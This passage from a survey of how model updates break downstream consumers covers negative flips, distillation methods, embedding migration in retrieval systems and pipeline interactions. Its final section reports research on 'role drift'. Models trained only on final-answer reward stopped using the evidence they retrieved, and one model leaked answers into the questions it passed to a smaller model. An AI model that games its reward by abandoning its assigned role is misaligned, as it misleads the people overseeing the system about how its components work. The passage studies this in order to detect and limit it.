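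Meta's remedy also relies on content. A model sorts ads into nested groups, such as food, then pizza, then pizza ads in English, and ads in the same group share embedding rows. When one pizza ad replaces another, the row keeps roughly the same meaning. Adding these groups as features reduced the average difference between the model's predictions for identical copies of an ad by 43%.

Both approaches depend on a content model that stays frozen. If Zalando replaced CLIP with a better model, every product embedding would change at once, and the rankers would again need retraining or a mapping back to the old embedding space.

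## Classifiers trained to keep the previous version's correct answers

BC-Aligner trained a new embedding model so that a matrix could recover the old embeddings from its output. Compatibility is simpler to define for a classifier, whose consumers receive a label instead of a list of numbers. The new version is compatible if it still gets right whatever the old one got right. From 2019 onward, several research teams trained classifiers with this aim. They disagreed about how to do it and about whether a new model should also keep some of the old one's mistakes.

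### When the consumer is a person

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the consumer is a person who takes advice from a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the team's workshop paper of the same year, gives the example of a doctor who relies on a 95% accurate model for elderly patients. Without the doctor knowing, a 98% accurate replacement makes its errors on exactly those patients.

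The compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. It equals 1 minus the negative flip rate, when that rate is calculated only over those answers.

To test whether compatibility matters, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which a simulated assistant judged whether boxes were defective. A worker could accept the advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for no reward. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about blue squares. After 75 of the 150 boxes, its accuracy rose to 85%.

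A worker who has learned the pattern accepts the advice on 80 boxes out of 100 and earns $3.20. If the update moves all 15 remaining errors to boxes where the worker accepts the advice, the same habits earn $2.60 on 65 boxes and lose $2.40 on the other 15, which leaves 20 cents. If the new version erred only on boxes the previous version also got wrong, the worker would still earn $3.20.

In the study, workers given an incompatible update did worse than they would have with no update, while compatible updates improved their results. The game was designed to keep workers from judging the boxes themselves, so an incompatible update might do less harm to a doctor who can recognize a bad prediction.

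Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The AUC rose every time, but the compatibility score ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. They therefore changed the loss:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_1(x) = y] \cdot L$$

Here $L$ is the new model's usual loss on an example, $h_1(x)$ is the old model's answer and $y$ is the correct one. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the old model was right and 0 otherwise, so setting $\lambda_c = 1$ doubles the loss on the examples the old model got right. As $\lambda_c$ grew, compatibility at first improved with little drop in performance, but further improvements reduced performance more.

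*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) later extended this loss to individual users to improve the trade-off, but the gains varied widely between users.

### Larger training sets with noisier labels

Engineers often improve a model by adding data they have not checked carefully. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this by training image classifiers on a small clean set and then on a larger one in which they had swapped some labels between two similar classes, such as cars and trucks. With 30% of those labels swapped, accuracy rose overall and on both affected classes, but a larger share of the remaining errors were ones the first model had not made. Above 40%, accuracy on the affected classes began to fall while overall accuracy was still rising.

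Measuring accuracy separately for each class can miss a drop in accuracy on a subset of the data. In a test on film reviews, researchers reversed the labels of some comedy reviews. When they reversed between 40% and 47% of them, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips (reviews that the old model classified correctly and the new one did not), compared with 20% when no labels were reversed. Engineers can therefore use a list of negative flips to find the faulty part of their data.

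To quantify the receipt-fraud example, the same team retrained a character reader on noisier data. Its overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. The team multiplied the accuracies for each character to estimate the chance of misreading a blacklisted name. For "Nlke", that chance rose from 55% to 86%. For "G00gle", it rose from 85% to 99%, so the blacklist would have missed that name most of the time even before the retraining. The team did not run a fraud system to test these estimates.

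Bansal's loss improved both accuracy and compatibility in noisy updates. Cars and trucks still often fared worse than the other classes and did not reach the accuracy that clean labels would have given. This makes sense because the loss gives extra weight to examples where the old model agrees with the label, but it leaves the wrong labels in the training data.

### Imitating the old classifier's scores

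Yan and colleagues named the general aim positive-congruent training: reducing the error rate and the negative flip rate together. Their method, focal distillation, builds on knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The new classifier minimizes

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{old model right on } x_i]\right) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\phi_{\text{new}}(x_i) - \phi_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

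where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\phi(x_i)$ is the list of scores a model gives to the possible classes before converting them to probabilities. The second part penalizes the new model for scoring an image differently from the old one. With the best settings, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, this penalty has a weight of 6 where the old model was right and 1 where it was wrong.

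The table shows results on ImageNet, with error and flips as percentages of all test images. The last column gives the old errors that an update corrects, which can be calculated by adding the negative flips to the fall in the error rate.

| Update | Ordinary training: error / flips | Focal distillation: error / flips | Old errors corrected: ordinary / focal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network retrained | 30.3 / 6.4 | 30.5 / 2.4 | 6.4 / 2.1 |
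| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 | 25.9 / 4.9 | 26.5 / 2.9 | 9.3 / 6.6 |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 22.9 / 4.0 | 23.8 / 2.6 | 11.4 / 9.0 |
| Twice the training images | 23.7 / 4.0 | 24.8 / 2.9 | 8.9 / 6.5 |
| Larger network and twice the data | 23.8 / 3.6 | 27.9 / 2.4 | 15.1 / 10.2 |
| 500 classes to 1,000 | 23.7 / 8.1 | 25.1 / 7.4 | 3.7 / 1.5 |

Yan and colleagues describe the increase in error as slight, which fits most of the rows. But in the fifth row, where the old model was much weaker than its replacement, focal distillation reduced flips by 1.1 points and lowered the new model's accuracy by 4.1 points. In every row, it also prevented more corrections than flips, because it kept the new model close to the old one's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

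Training the new model to imitate the old one only where the old one was right worked poorly. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, retraining the same network produced flips on 5.3% of images, compared with 3.9% when it imitated the old model's scores on all the training examples. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behavior from all the examples to reproduce it on new images. Putting too much weight on the old model's correct answers also failed, and the flip rate rose to 6.9% with $\beta = 20$.

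They also tested a "naive" baseline identical to Bansal's loss. On a set of wildlife photographs, it made both error and flips considerably worse. When they changed to a larger network, however, it reduced error from 25.9% to 24.4% and flips from 4.9% to 3.8%. Bansal and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, as giving extra weight to the old model's successes worked better than imitating the old model in all three of their tasks. Their old models had learned from only 200 examples and gave unreliable probabilities, which made them poor models to imitate. The best method therefore seems to depend on how good the old model is.

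Focal distillation protects only the behavior it measures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that focal distillation isn't designed to address robustness, so an updated model could keep the previous version's correct answers on ordinary images and still be easier to fool with manipulated ones.

### Why averaging several networks reduces flips

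Yan and colleagues found that ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, had fewer flips even when the old and new versions shared only their training data. With 16 networks in each version, flips fell from 6.4% to 1.7%.

Suppose training runs differ by chance, and 70% of them would produce a network that classifies a particular image correctly. The probability of a flip, where the old network is right and an independently trained new one is wrong, is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. If each version is instead a majority vote of 15 such networks, it is right about 95% of the time, and the probability of a flip falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%. For an image that only 30% of networks would classify correctly, the vote is almost always wrong, and the probability of a flip falls by the same amount. Voting can therefore reduce flips without improving accuracy, because it averages out some of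 the chance differences between training runs.

This explains why accuracy soon leveled off while flips kept falling as Yan and colleagues added networks. But running 16 networks takes about 16 times as much computation as running one, which they consider impractical for large systems. The benefit is also smaller when only the new version is an ensemble. In the example, the average probability of a flip over the two images would fall from 21% to only 16%.

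### From images to language

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in classifiers built on BERT, a language model that engineers adapt to specific tasks with further training. In recognizing duplicate questions, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but produced negative flips on 2.82% of the questions. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) extended the evidence to tasks whose answers have several linked parts. Changing only the random seed produced a negative flip rate of at least 1.55%, and in the worst updates about three in ten of the new model's errors were regressions.

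Xie and colleagues wanted to minimize the classification loss while allowing no negative flips. The number of flips can't guide gradient-based training because it doesn't change smoothly with the model's weights. They instead penalized the difference between the old and new models' probabilities, only on examples that the new model was currently flipping.

| Average over seven tasks | Ordinary: accuracy / flips | Distillation: accuracy / flips | Ensemble of five: accuracy / flips |
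|---|---|---|---|
| Same BERT, new random seed | 84.1% / 4.3% | 85.8% / 3.0% | 85.4% / 1.9% |
| Larger BERT | 86.1% / 4.6% | 87.3% / 2.9% | 86.7% / 3.6% |

Distillation also improved accuracy here, so the trade-off isn't universal. But the averages weight every task equally, and most of the improvement came from small tasks. In the update to the larger BERT, flips fell by more than half on two tasks with test sets of about 300 and 400 examples, but by only 4% to 13% on the three largest tasks.

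The team also got some of an ensemble's benefit from a single model. They trained 20 copies of the classifier on one of the small tasks and chose the copy that, on average, caused the fewest flips when it replaced one of the others. Its flip rate was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for a typical copy and 3.1% for an ensemble. This method takes more compute for training but no extra compute to run the model.

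A new model that keeps the old answers on a benchmark may not have kept the skill behind them. Xie and colleagues checked this with sets of sentences generated from templates, each set testing one skill, such as recognizing that two sentences mean the same when one swaps a word for its synonym. Over ten such tests and five training runs, the ordinary update to the larger BERT flipped 38% of the cases. Distillation reduced this to 20%, but the ensemble only to 33%. Distillation cut flips from 77% to 20% on the synonym test but raised them from 12% to 41% on a test of "he" and "she". Single runs tended to pass or fail a whole test, so these averages are very uncertain, but they show that a lower flip rate on one test set guarantees little about a particular skill.

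### Adapters for a language model that changes underneath them

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied a common setup in which a company adapts a general language model to each task by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. When the underlying model changes, the company has to retrain the adapters. Even with the same training procedure, updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on a sentence-completion test, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong.

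MUSCLE starts from the newly trained adapter and trains it further. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, it checks whether the adapted model predicts the token correctly. If so, training moves the adapted model's probabilities toward those of the ordinary new model, and if not, toward those of the old model.

| Task and update | Accuracy: old / ordinary new / MUSCLE | Flips: ordinary / MUSCLE |
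|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% / 72.9% / 79.5% | 10.3% / 6.1% |
| Sentence completion, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% / 78.0% / 77.9% | 3.1% / 3.3% |
| School math, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% / 48.2% / 50.7% | 5.9% / 4.2% |
| School math, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% / 30.0% / 27.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% |

The 40% reduction in flips that the paper highlights is the best result and comes from the first row. Part of the reduction is due to higher accuracy, since a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent (the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate). In the first row, this ratio falls from 52% to 41%, a reduction of about a fifth.

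MUSCLE had little effect when the new model was already far better than the old one, and in the last row, imitating a very weak model lowered accuracy by three points. MUSCLE also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so it can't be used for updates such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

### Whether to keep the old mistakes

Yan and colleagues wanted the new model to resemble the old one only where the old one was right, but accepted some imitation of its mistakes because this reduced flips. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that keeping mistakes consistent is valuable in itself. Someone who has learned to work around a wrong answer may be worse off with a different wrong answer, although neither kind of flip rate counts this change. Broader imitation also did better in their tests. On a common-sense test, drawing on the old model wherever the new one was wrong reduced flips by 34%,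 compared with 20% when they drew on the old model only where it was right.

The argument is strongest for consumers that can't adapt, such as a handwritten blacklist built around particular misreadings, and weaker for people who would gladly stop working around an error if the model corrected it. Imitating the old model can also carry over its biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge but did not test.

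Compatibility may not be worth pursuing at all. Srivastava and colleagues note that a benchmark may contain cases that rarely occur in practice, and that when the stakes are low it can be better to lose some previously correct answers in return for higher accuracy. Apart from the box-judging game, the experiments described here counted flips only in the model itself, so they don't show how much a real consumer of the model's output would gain from compatibility.

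### Margins, transplants and abstention

Adding classes was the hardest case for Yan and colleagues. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes the problem to margins, the distances between correct predictions and the boundary with another class. New classes add boundaries and shrink these margins, so a slight shift can turn even a confident correct answer into a wrong one. Its training method tries to preserve the margins of the original classes.

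In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried to restore lost abilities without training. They ran two language models on the same problems, found the layers whose activity differed most, and copied the weights of those layers from the better model into the worse one. Copying works only between layers with matching names and dimensions.

One paper reports that copying parts of the newer Phi-3.5 into the older Phi-3 doubled its accuracy in math, but only from 3 to 6 correct answers out of 50. After a bad update, the repair that matters is copying parts of the old model into the new one. When the models could write at most 128 tokens, Phi-3 solved 15 problems and Phi-3.5 solved 8, and a transplant from Phi-3 raised Phi-3.5 to 13. With a limit of 512 tokens, Phi-3.5 was the better model, so the lost ability may have been only a difference in how soon each model reached its final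 answer.

The researchers also tried five transplant sizes for each limit and reported the best one's score on the same 50 problems they used to choose it, which makes the gains look larger than they would on new problems. They measured only math, so they can't tell whether the transplants damaged other abilities. The results suggest only that quick repair without retraining is worth testing.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) provides stronger evidence for a narrower task. A model that answers multiple-choice questions about images should abstain by choosing "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. But training it to do this can also make it abstain on questions it used to answer correctly. Zhang sets a limit on these losses and tries to get as many correct abstentions as possible without exceeding it.

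ReFrain leaves the answering model unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's scores for the first token of its answer to estimate how likely the question is to be answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang uses separate data to set the threshold at the highest value that keeps lost answers within the limit.

| Method | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost | Old errors corrected |
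|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, limit of zero | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, limit of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, a trained rival | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training to abstain | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

The losses are out of 5,626 answerable questions. The limit applies to the data used to set the threshold, so a limit of zero doesn't guarantee zero losses on other data. The system lost two answers with one other starting model and four with another. ReFrain can only replace an answer with an abstention, so it cannot correct an old error on an answerable question. On a separate confirmation set, ordinary training lost four correct answers out of 912 questions, but it corrected five errors and abstained correctly more often than ReFrain. A strict limit is therefore most justified when losing an existing correct answer is much worse than missing an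 improvement.

Most of these methods require training the new model. Focal distillation also needs the old model's scores on the training examples, and MUSCLE needs the new base model's weights and the old model's probabilities. Transplantation avoids training but needs both models' weights. ReFrain leaves the model unchanged but needs its scores for every token in its vocabulary. A customer who receives only text from someone else's model can count how many correct answers an update has lost, but can't use any of these methods to recover them.

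## Retrieval-augmented generation when one stage is replaced

Teams often build retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems from models that other organizations have trained, so they can't train a replacement to imitate its predecessor. A RAG system lets a language model answer questions from documents it may never have seen in training, such as a company's internal policies. An embedding model first turns each passage of the documents into an embedding, which the system stores in an index. When someone asks a question, the same model embeds it, and the system retrieves the passages with the most similar embeddings. A reranker, which usually processes the question and a passage together, then reorders the retrieved passages by relevance. Finally, the language model, called the generator, writes an answer from the first few passages.

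Replacing the embedding model breaks search immediately unless the team also updates the index. A new reranker or generator rarely breaks anything outright, but it may improve the system much less than expected from its standalone test results.

### New queries over an old index

Suppose the old embedding model maps a company's leave policy to (1, 0), its expenses policy to (0, 1), and a question about leave to (1, 0). The question's dot product is 1 with the leave policy and 0 with the expenses policy, so the system retrieves the right document.

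A new model rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, so the question's embedding becomes (0, 1). As with the recommender embeddings, re-encoding both policies with the new model would leave every score unchanged. But if the index still holds the old embeddings, the question scores 0 against the leave policy and 1 against the expenses policy. The system then returns the wrong document with a perfect score and no error message.

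The standard remedy is to encode every document again, build a second index and switch to it. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes days of computing for hundreds of millions of documents, and that keeping the old index doubles the storage until the team can delete it. Engineers in image search call re-encoding a stored collection backfilling. To avoid it, Shen and colleagues (2020) proposed training the new model so that its queries would work with the old index.

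A team that uses a released model can instead learn an adapter that maps the new model's query embeddings into the old space, much like the matrices that convert recommender embeddings to an older version. The team encodes a sample of documents with the new model and fits the adapter to bring each embedding as close as possible to the old embedding of the same document.

In the two-dimensional example, the best map rotates the question vector back by 90 degrees, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the search works again.

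*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) compared three kinds of map. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection. A low-rank map compresses the embedding to 64 numbers, expands it again and adds a constant. A small neural network adds a correction to the new embedding, so it can bend the space as well as rotate it. Each map was trained on 20,000 documents, 2% of a database of a million items. The text tests used three collections and an update from MiniLM to MPNet, and the image test used an update between two sizes of CLIP. The table gives Recall@10, the share of the correct items that appear among the first ten results, as a percentage of what re-encoding everything would achieve.

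| Map applied to new queries | Three text collections | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59–72% | 64% |
| Rotation | 95–97% | 94% |
| Low-rank map | 97–98% | 96% |
| Small network | 98–99% | 98% |

The maps added less than 10 microseconds to each query. They worked less well when the two models had little in common. When the old model was GloVe, a much older method that averages fixed word vectors, the small network recovered only 71.5%. A single map also worked poorly when different kinds of document had moved in different ways. In a database built to show this, a single map recovered 85%, while separate maps for two groups of documents averaged 94%.

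The first row of the table is hard to interpret because MiniLM's embeddings have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768, and Vejendla doesn't explain how unadapted queries could search the old index. The claimed hundredfold saving in computing is based on an estimate of about 100 GPU-hours to re-encode and index a million items, but Vejendla elsewhere estimates that the re-encoding takes an hour or less.

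### Whether an adapter beats the old model

An adapter is trained to reproduce the old model's embeddings, so a perfect one would convert each of the new model's query embeddings into the one the old model would have produced. The search would then return the same results as before the update. A team can get those results more simply by continuing to encode queries with the old model. An adapter is therefore useful only if its errors happen to improve the results, or if the team can no longer run the old model.

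Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have compared adapters with the wrong baseline. Vejendla counted a result as correct if the new model would have chosen it, and reported how close each adapter came to the new model. But a team needs to know whether the adapter finds more relevant documents than its current system. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used a million passages from web pages and human judgments of relevance, the old model, MiniLM, had a Recall@10 of 0.8335 and its replacement, bge-base, had 0.8805. An adapter has to recover 94.7% of the new model's score just to match the old model. This figure gets closer to 100% as the upgrade gets smaller.

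The best adapter for that pair recovered 64%. Across 15 pairs of models and five types of adapter, adapters beat the old model for only one pair. Both models in that pair came from the Qwen3-Embedding family, and the best adapter gained 0.0044, about 11% of the gain from a full upgrade. For one pair of code-search models, an adapter recovered 99% of the new model's score but did worse than the old model, which scored 99.9% as high as the new one.

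These results don't refute Vejendla's figures, since the models, the data and the definition of a correct result all differed. Vejendla also used whole documents as queries, which resemble the adapters' training data. Zhao and colleagues used short questions, although they also tried training the adapters on questions. But the decision to update should depend on the comparison with the old model, and there the evidence for adapters is poor.

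### Re-encoding later

A more successful approach uses the old index only to suggest candidates. The old model embeds the query and retrieves, say, 50 documents. The new model encodes any of these it hasn't already encoded, then ranks them all. The system re-encodes the rest of the collection in the background. Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with the alternatives in simulated migrations. The table shows their results for the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, including the share of documents re-encoded by the time all the test queries had arrived.

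| What answers queries during the migration | Recall@10 | Documents re-encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, until the new index is ready | 0.834 | 3% |
| New model through the best adapter | 0.56 | – |
| New model reorders 25 old candidates | 0.870 | 15% |
| New model reorders 50 old candidates | 0.878 | 26% |
| New model reorders 25 old candidates plus keyword matches | 0.881 | 84% |
| New model over a complete new index | 0.881 | 100% |

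With 50 candidates, the system got nearly all the benefit after re-encoding about a quarter of the collection. This makes each early query slower. Encoding 50 documents took between 31 and 187 milliseconds, depending on the model, and longer when the background work was using the same processor.

A team can predict the re-encoding from the old index alone. Let $P(d)$ be the probability that a random query has document $d$ among its candidates. The probability that none of the first $m$ queries needs the document is $(1-P(d))^m$, so with $N$ documents the expected share re-encoded on demand is

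$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\left(1-P(d)\right)^m$$

The test had 6,980 queries with 50 candidates each. If the candidates were spread evenly over the collection, the system would need to re-encode 29.5% of it. It actually re-encoded 25% to 27%, depending on the old model, because some documents were candidates for many queries. The formula predicted the simulated re-encoding workload to within 1%. On the full collection of 8.8 million passages, the same queries required re-encoding only about 4%.

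A team that wants to delete the old index eventually has to encode every document with the new model, whatever it does in the meantime. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reuse affects only the timing of re-encoding and the quality of search until then. This follows from the need to re-encode every document, so it needs no experiment. Vejendla also describes adapters as a way to defer re-encoding. The conclusion wouldn't apply to a team willing to keep the old index indefinitely for documents that nobody searches for.

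They recommend first checking that the new model is noticeably better on the team's own collection. They treated differences of up to 0.005 in Recall@10 as negligible, and three of their 13 main comparisons fell within that range, including a control that compared a model with itself. A team that skips an update within that range loses no noticeable recall. A small sample of the collection is unreliable for this check. Samples understated the new model's advantage in 100 of 108 trials, because a smaller collection contains fewer misleading documents.

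### When re-encoding made search worse

Re-encoding everything isn't always best either. In *Query Drift Compensation*, Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one embedding model on five collections in turn, covering web search, general knowledge, fact checking and finance. Each collection kept the index the model built just after learning it. By the end, queries from the latest version were searching indexes made by up to four earlier versions.

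The repair is simpler than an adapter. After each round of training, the researchers passed the new training queries through the old and new versions and calculated the average difference between the two embeddings:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(f_{\text{new}}(q)-f_{\text{old}}(q)\right)$$

They then subtracted $\Delta$ from each new query before searching an old index. Subtraction works here because each version began from the previous one's weights and shifted only slightly. It couldn't correct the 90-degree rotation, which moves different queries in different directions.

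The scores are nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten results. Without repair, the average over the five collections was 49.4 out of 100. Subtracting the shift raised it to 53.5. Re-encoding all the older collections with the latest version, which takes far more computation, raised it only to 50.1 and lowered the score on two of the collections. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions answered from Wikipedia, the score fell from 50.4 to 45.7.

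The latest version had partly forgotten the earlier collections, so it produced worse embeddings for them than the ones already stored. Its document embeddings had also moved further than its query embeddings, so the two matched poorly. Goswami and colleagues contrast this with image search, where researchers had considered backfilling the best achievable result. The finding applies to a model that a team keeps training on narrow new data, and the repair requires knowing which collection each query is meant for. A new general-purpose model would be less likely to have this problem, but a team could easily test for it before deleting an old index.

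### Gains that don't add up

Even when the queries and the index match, a new component may still help less than expected. Developers usually test a new reranker or a new way of splitting documents by adding it to a simple pipeline, and teams then assume that several such improvements will add up. In October 2026, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, researchers at IBM and the Weizmann Institute of Science, tested this assumption in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. They varied eight stages of a RAG system: the embedding model, the splitting of documents, the information added to passages before indexing, the search method, the rewriting of queries, the reranker, the compression of retrieved text, and checks by a language model.

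The study tested 167 of the 30,720 possible combinations of its chosen options, selected to separate the effects of the stages as well as possible, and added targeted tests for a total of 450 configurations. It merged eight public benchmarks into one collection of about 5,000 documents, so that medical, financial and general questions all drew results from the same index.

The basic pipeline had an nDCG@10 of 0.412 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three most helpful changes to retrieval, tested one at a time, were adding a reranker, switching off a rule that favors variety among the results, and attaching information about the whole document to each passage. Their separate gains of 0.084, 0.062 and 0.046 add up to an improvement of 46.6%, but a pipeline with all three improved by only 17.2%. Across 17 combinations, Levy and colleagues calculated a median shortfall of 41% of the predicted gain,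 with a range of 7% to 72%.

The paper attributes the shortfall to overlap between the changes. For example, a reranker removes many of the poor results that one of the other changes would have removed. The combined pipeline also differed from the basic one in other ways, such as how it split documents, so the 17.2% doesn't measure the effect of the three changes alone.

Two upgrades can fall short of their expected combined gain without causing a regression. Suppose a pipeline finds the right passage for 60 of 100 questions. A new embedding model alone raises this to 70, and a reranker alone raises it to 68, so the two together would reach 78 if their gains added up. If they reach 73, the reranker still helps the upgraded pipeline, but by 3 questions instead of 8. If they reach only 67, adding the reranker has caused a regression from 70.

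All 17 combinations kept some gain over the basic pipeline, since no shortfall reached 100%. But the combined pipeline scored 0.483, while the largest of the three gains alone would have raised the score to 0.496. With only 93 test queries, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the other changes added anything to the best one.

Levy and colleagues removed one component at a time from finished pipelines and found clearer examples of components that may have done harm. The table shows how much each component raised or lowered nDCG@10 in two of these pipelines.

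| Component | Balanced pipeline | Most elaborate pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | +0.072 | +0.061 |
| Document information added to passages | +0.055 | +0.041 |
| Searching with an invented answer to the question | −0.008 | +0.031 |
| Reordering the retrieved text | −0.015 | +0.003 |
| Adding related terms to the query | not used | −0.018 |
| A language model that checks results and searches again | not used | −0.021 |

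The first two components helped in both pipelines. The next two helped in one pipeline and hurt in the other, and the last two lowered retrieval quality where the team had used them. Levy and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the smaller differences may not replicate. In an earlier test, they measured the effect of using a reranker together with a different balance of keyword and embedding search. The gain from both changes together was 0.110 less than the sum of their separate gains on one set of queries and 0.027 more on another.

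Their results suggest that updating one stage changes how useful the others are. The benefit of a reranker depended on the embedding model, probably because a reranker has less to correct when the first search is already good. A stronger generator helped the simplest pipeline far more than the most elaborate one. After upgrading either model, a team may no longer need some of the components it added to make up for the old one.

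Answer quality has to be measured separately. Levy and colleagues used faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, as judged by a language model. Adding the faithfulness gains measured for individual components gave a predicted improvement of 28%, and the best pipeline improved by 32%. The gains look nearly additive, but this match is only suggestive because the best pipeline didn't consist of exactly the components whose gains were added.

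A better test crossed five ways of rewriting queries with four ways of checking results. The two stages affected each other (p = 0.007), but their interaction explained only about 3% of the variation in faithfulness that remained after accounting for their separate effects. Levy and colleagues had said in advance that they would look for interactions explaining at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, and they found none. The strong evidence against adding up separate gains therefore comes from retrieval. Retrieval quality and faithfulness also had almost no correlation across pipelines (−0.01), so an update that improves one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

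### Rankings that change with the size of the collection

A pipeline can also lose its advantage over another when the document collection grows. Levy and colleagues added up to 195,000 documents irrelevant to the test questions and compared their standard pipeline with the balanced one.

| Documents | Standard pipeline, nDCG@10 | Balanced pipeline, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.510 | 0.504 |
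| 25,000 | 0.496 | 0.508 |
| 50,000 | 0.456 | 0.488 |
| 200,000 | 0.432 | 0.491 |

The balanced pipeline's lead at 200,000 documents is statistically significant over three runs. The standard pipeline's lead at 5,000 is tiny and comes from a single run, so the two may have been equal there. Either way, a team that compared them on a small test collection would have had no reason to pick the balanced pipeline, which did better at 200,000. The three runs also used the same added documents, and a different selection might change the collection size at which the pipelines' results diverge.

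### Swapping rerankers and generators between systems

In Levy and colleagues' study, the components came from different developers and had not adapted to one another. Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, trained a reranker and a generator together, rewarding both models when the final answer contained the correct answer. They then replaced one or both of the trained models with the original versions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on four benchmarks. All the training questions came from PopQA, the first benchmark in the table.

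| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.8 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 49.7 |
| Trained | Original | 66.3 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Original | Trained | 70.1 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 56.1 |
| Trained | Trained | 71.3 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 58.3 |

The trained reranker barely helped the original generator, and it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 0.7 points. With the generator it was trained alongside, the same reranker raised accuracy on that benchmark by 2.7 points. Updating both components together therefore gained more than the sum of the gains from updating each alone, the opposite of what Levy and colleagues found. When Song and colleagues put their reranker into two other RAG systems, it helped only slightly and sometimes hurt performance. They report no repeated runs, so drops of less than a point may be due to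 chance, but on all four benchmarks the reranker helped more when paired with the generator it was trained alongside.

The trained generator was far more portable and brought gains of 4 to 7 points with the original reranker. But *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (Ke, Zhao et al., 2026), which compared seven retrieval methods and six generators on tasks such as writing and repairing code, found that the choice of retrieval method often affected the results more than the choice of generator. Which component matters more depends on how much the available options differ, so a team choosing between similar generators and very different retrievers will find that the retriever matters more.

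### Training that moves work between models

Joint training can fit the parts of a system to one another, but it can also shift work from one part to another. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) call this shift "role drift". They trained two systems by reinforcement learning, rewarding the models only for correct final answers.

In the first system, one model wrote a search query, a fixed keyword search found a passage, and a second model, the reader, used the passage to answer a yes-or-no question. Accuracy rose during training. To see whether the reader was still using the passages, the researchers replaced them with altered ones that implied the opposite answer. For a question about whether two mountains are in the same state, for example, the altered passage moved one from California to Nevada. Before training, the reader's answer matched the altered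 passage 86% of the time. After training, it matched 54% of the time, barely above the 50.6% expected from a reader that ignored the passages. The search sometimes returned a wrong passage, so answering from memory was often a more reliable way to earn the reward.

The second system had a large model that broke a hard question into simpler ones and a much smaller model that answered them. During training, the share of these simpler questions that already contained the final answer rose from 14% to 60%. The large model was solving the problem itself, and the small one only had to copy the answer. When the researchers used training that restricted the large model to breaking questions down, 86% of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

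Their method compares the large model's predictions under its usual instructions with its predictions under neutral ones. For a possible next token $v$, the effect of the instructions is

$$u(v)=\log p(v \mid \text{role instructions})-\log p(v \mid \text{neutral instructions})$$

The method penalizes changes in this effect during training, except for a shift that is the same for every token. The model can still improve at its task, but its instructions have to keep influencing it in the same way. In both systems, the penalty kept the models close to their original roles but reduced accuracy somewhat.

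Role drift makes later replacements hard to interpret. If a team gave the first system a much better search method, the trained reader would gain little from it, and the team might wrongly conclude that the new search was no better. If the team updated the documents, the reader might keep giving the old answers. A new reader that relied on the retrieved passages would reintroduce the search errors that the old reader had learned to ignore. In the second system, a new large model that only asked questions would leave the small model with problems it might be unable to solve. The replacement would look like a regression even if it did its own job better.

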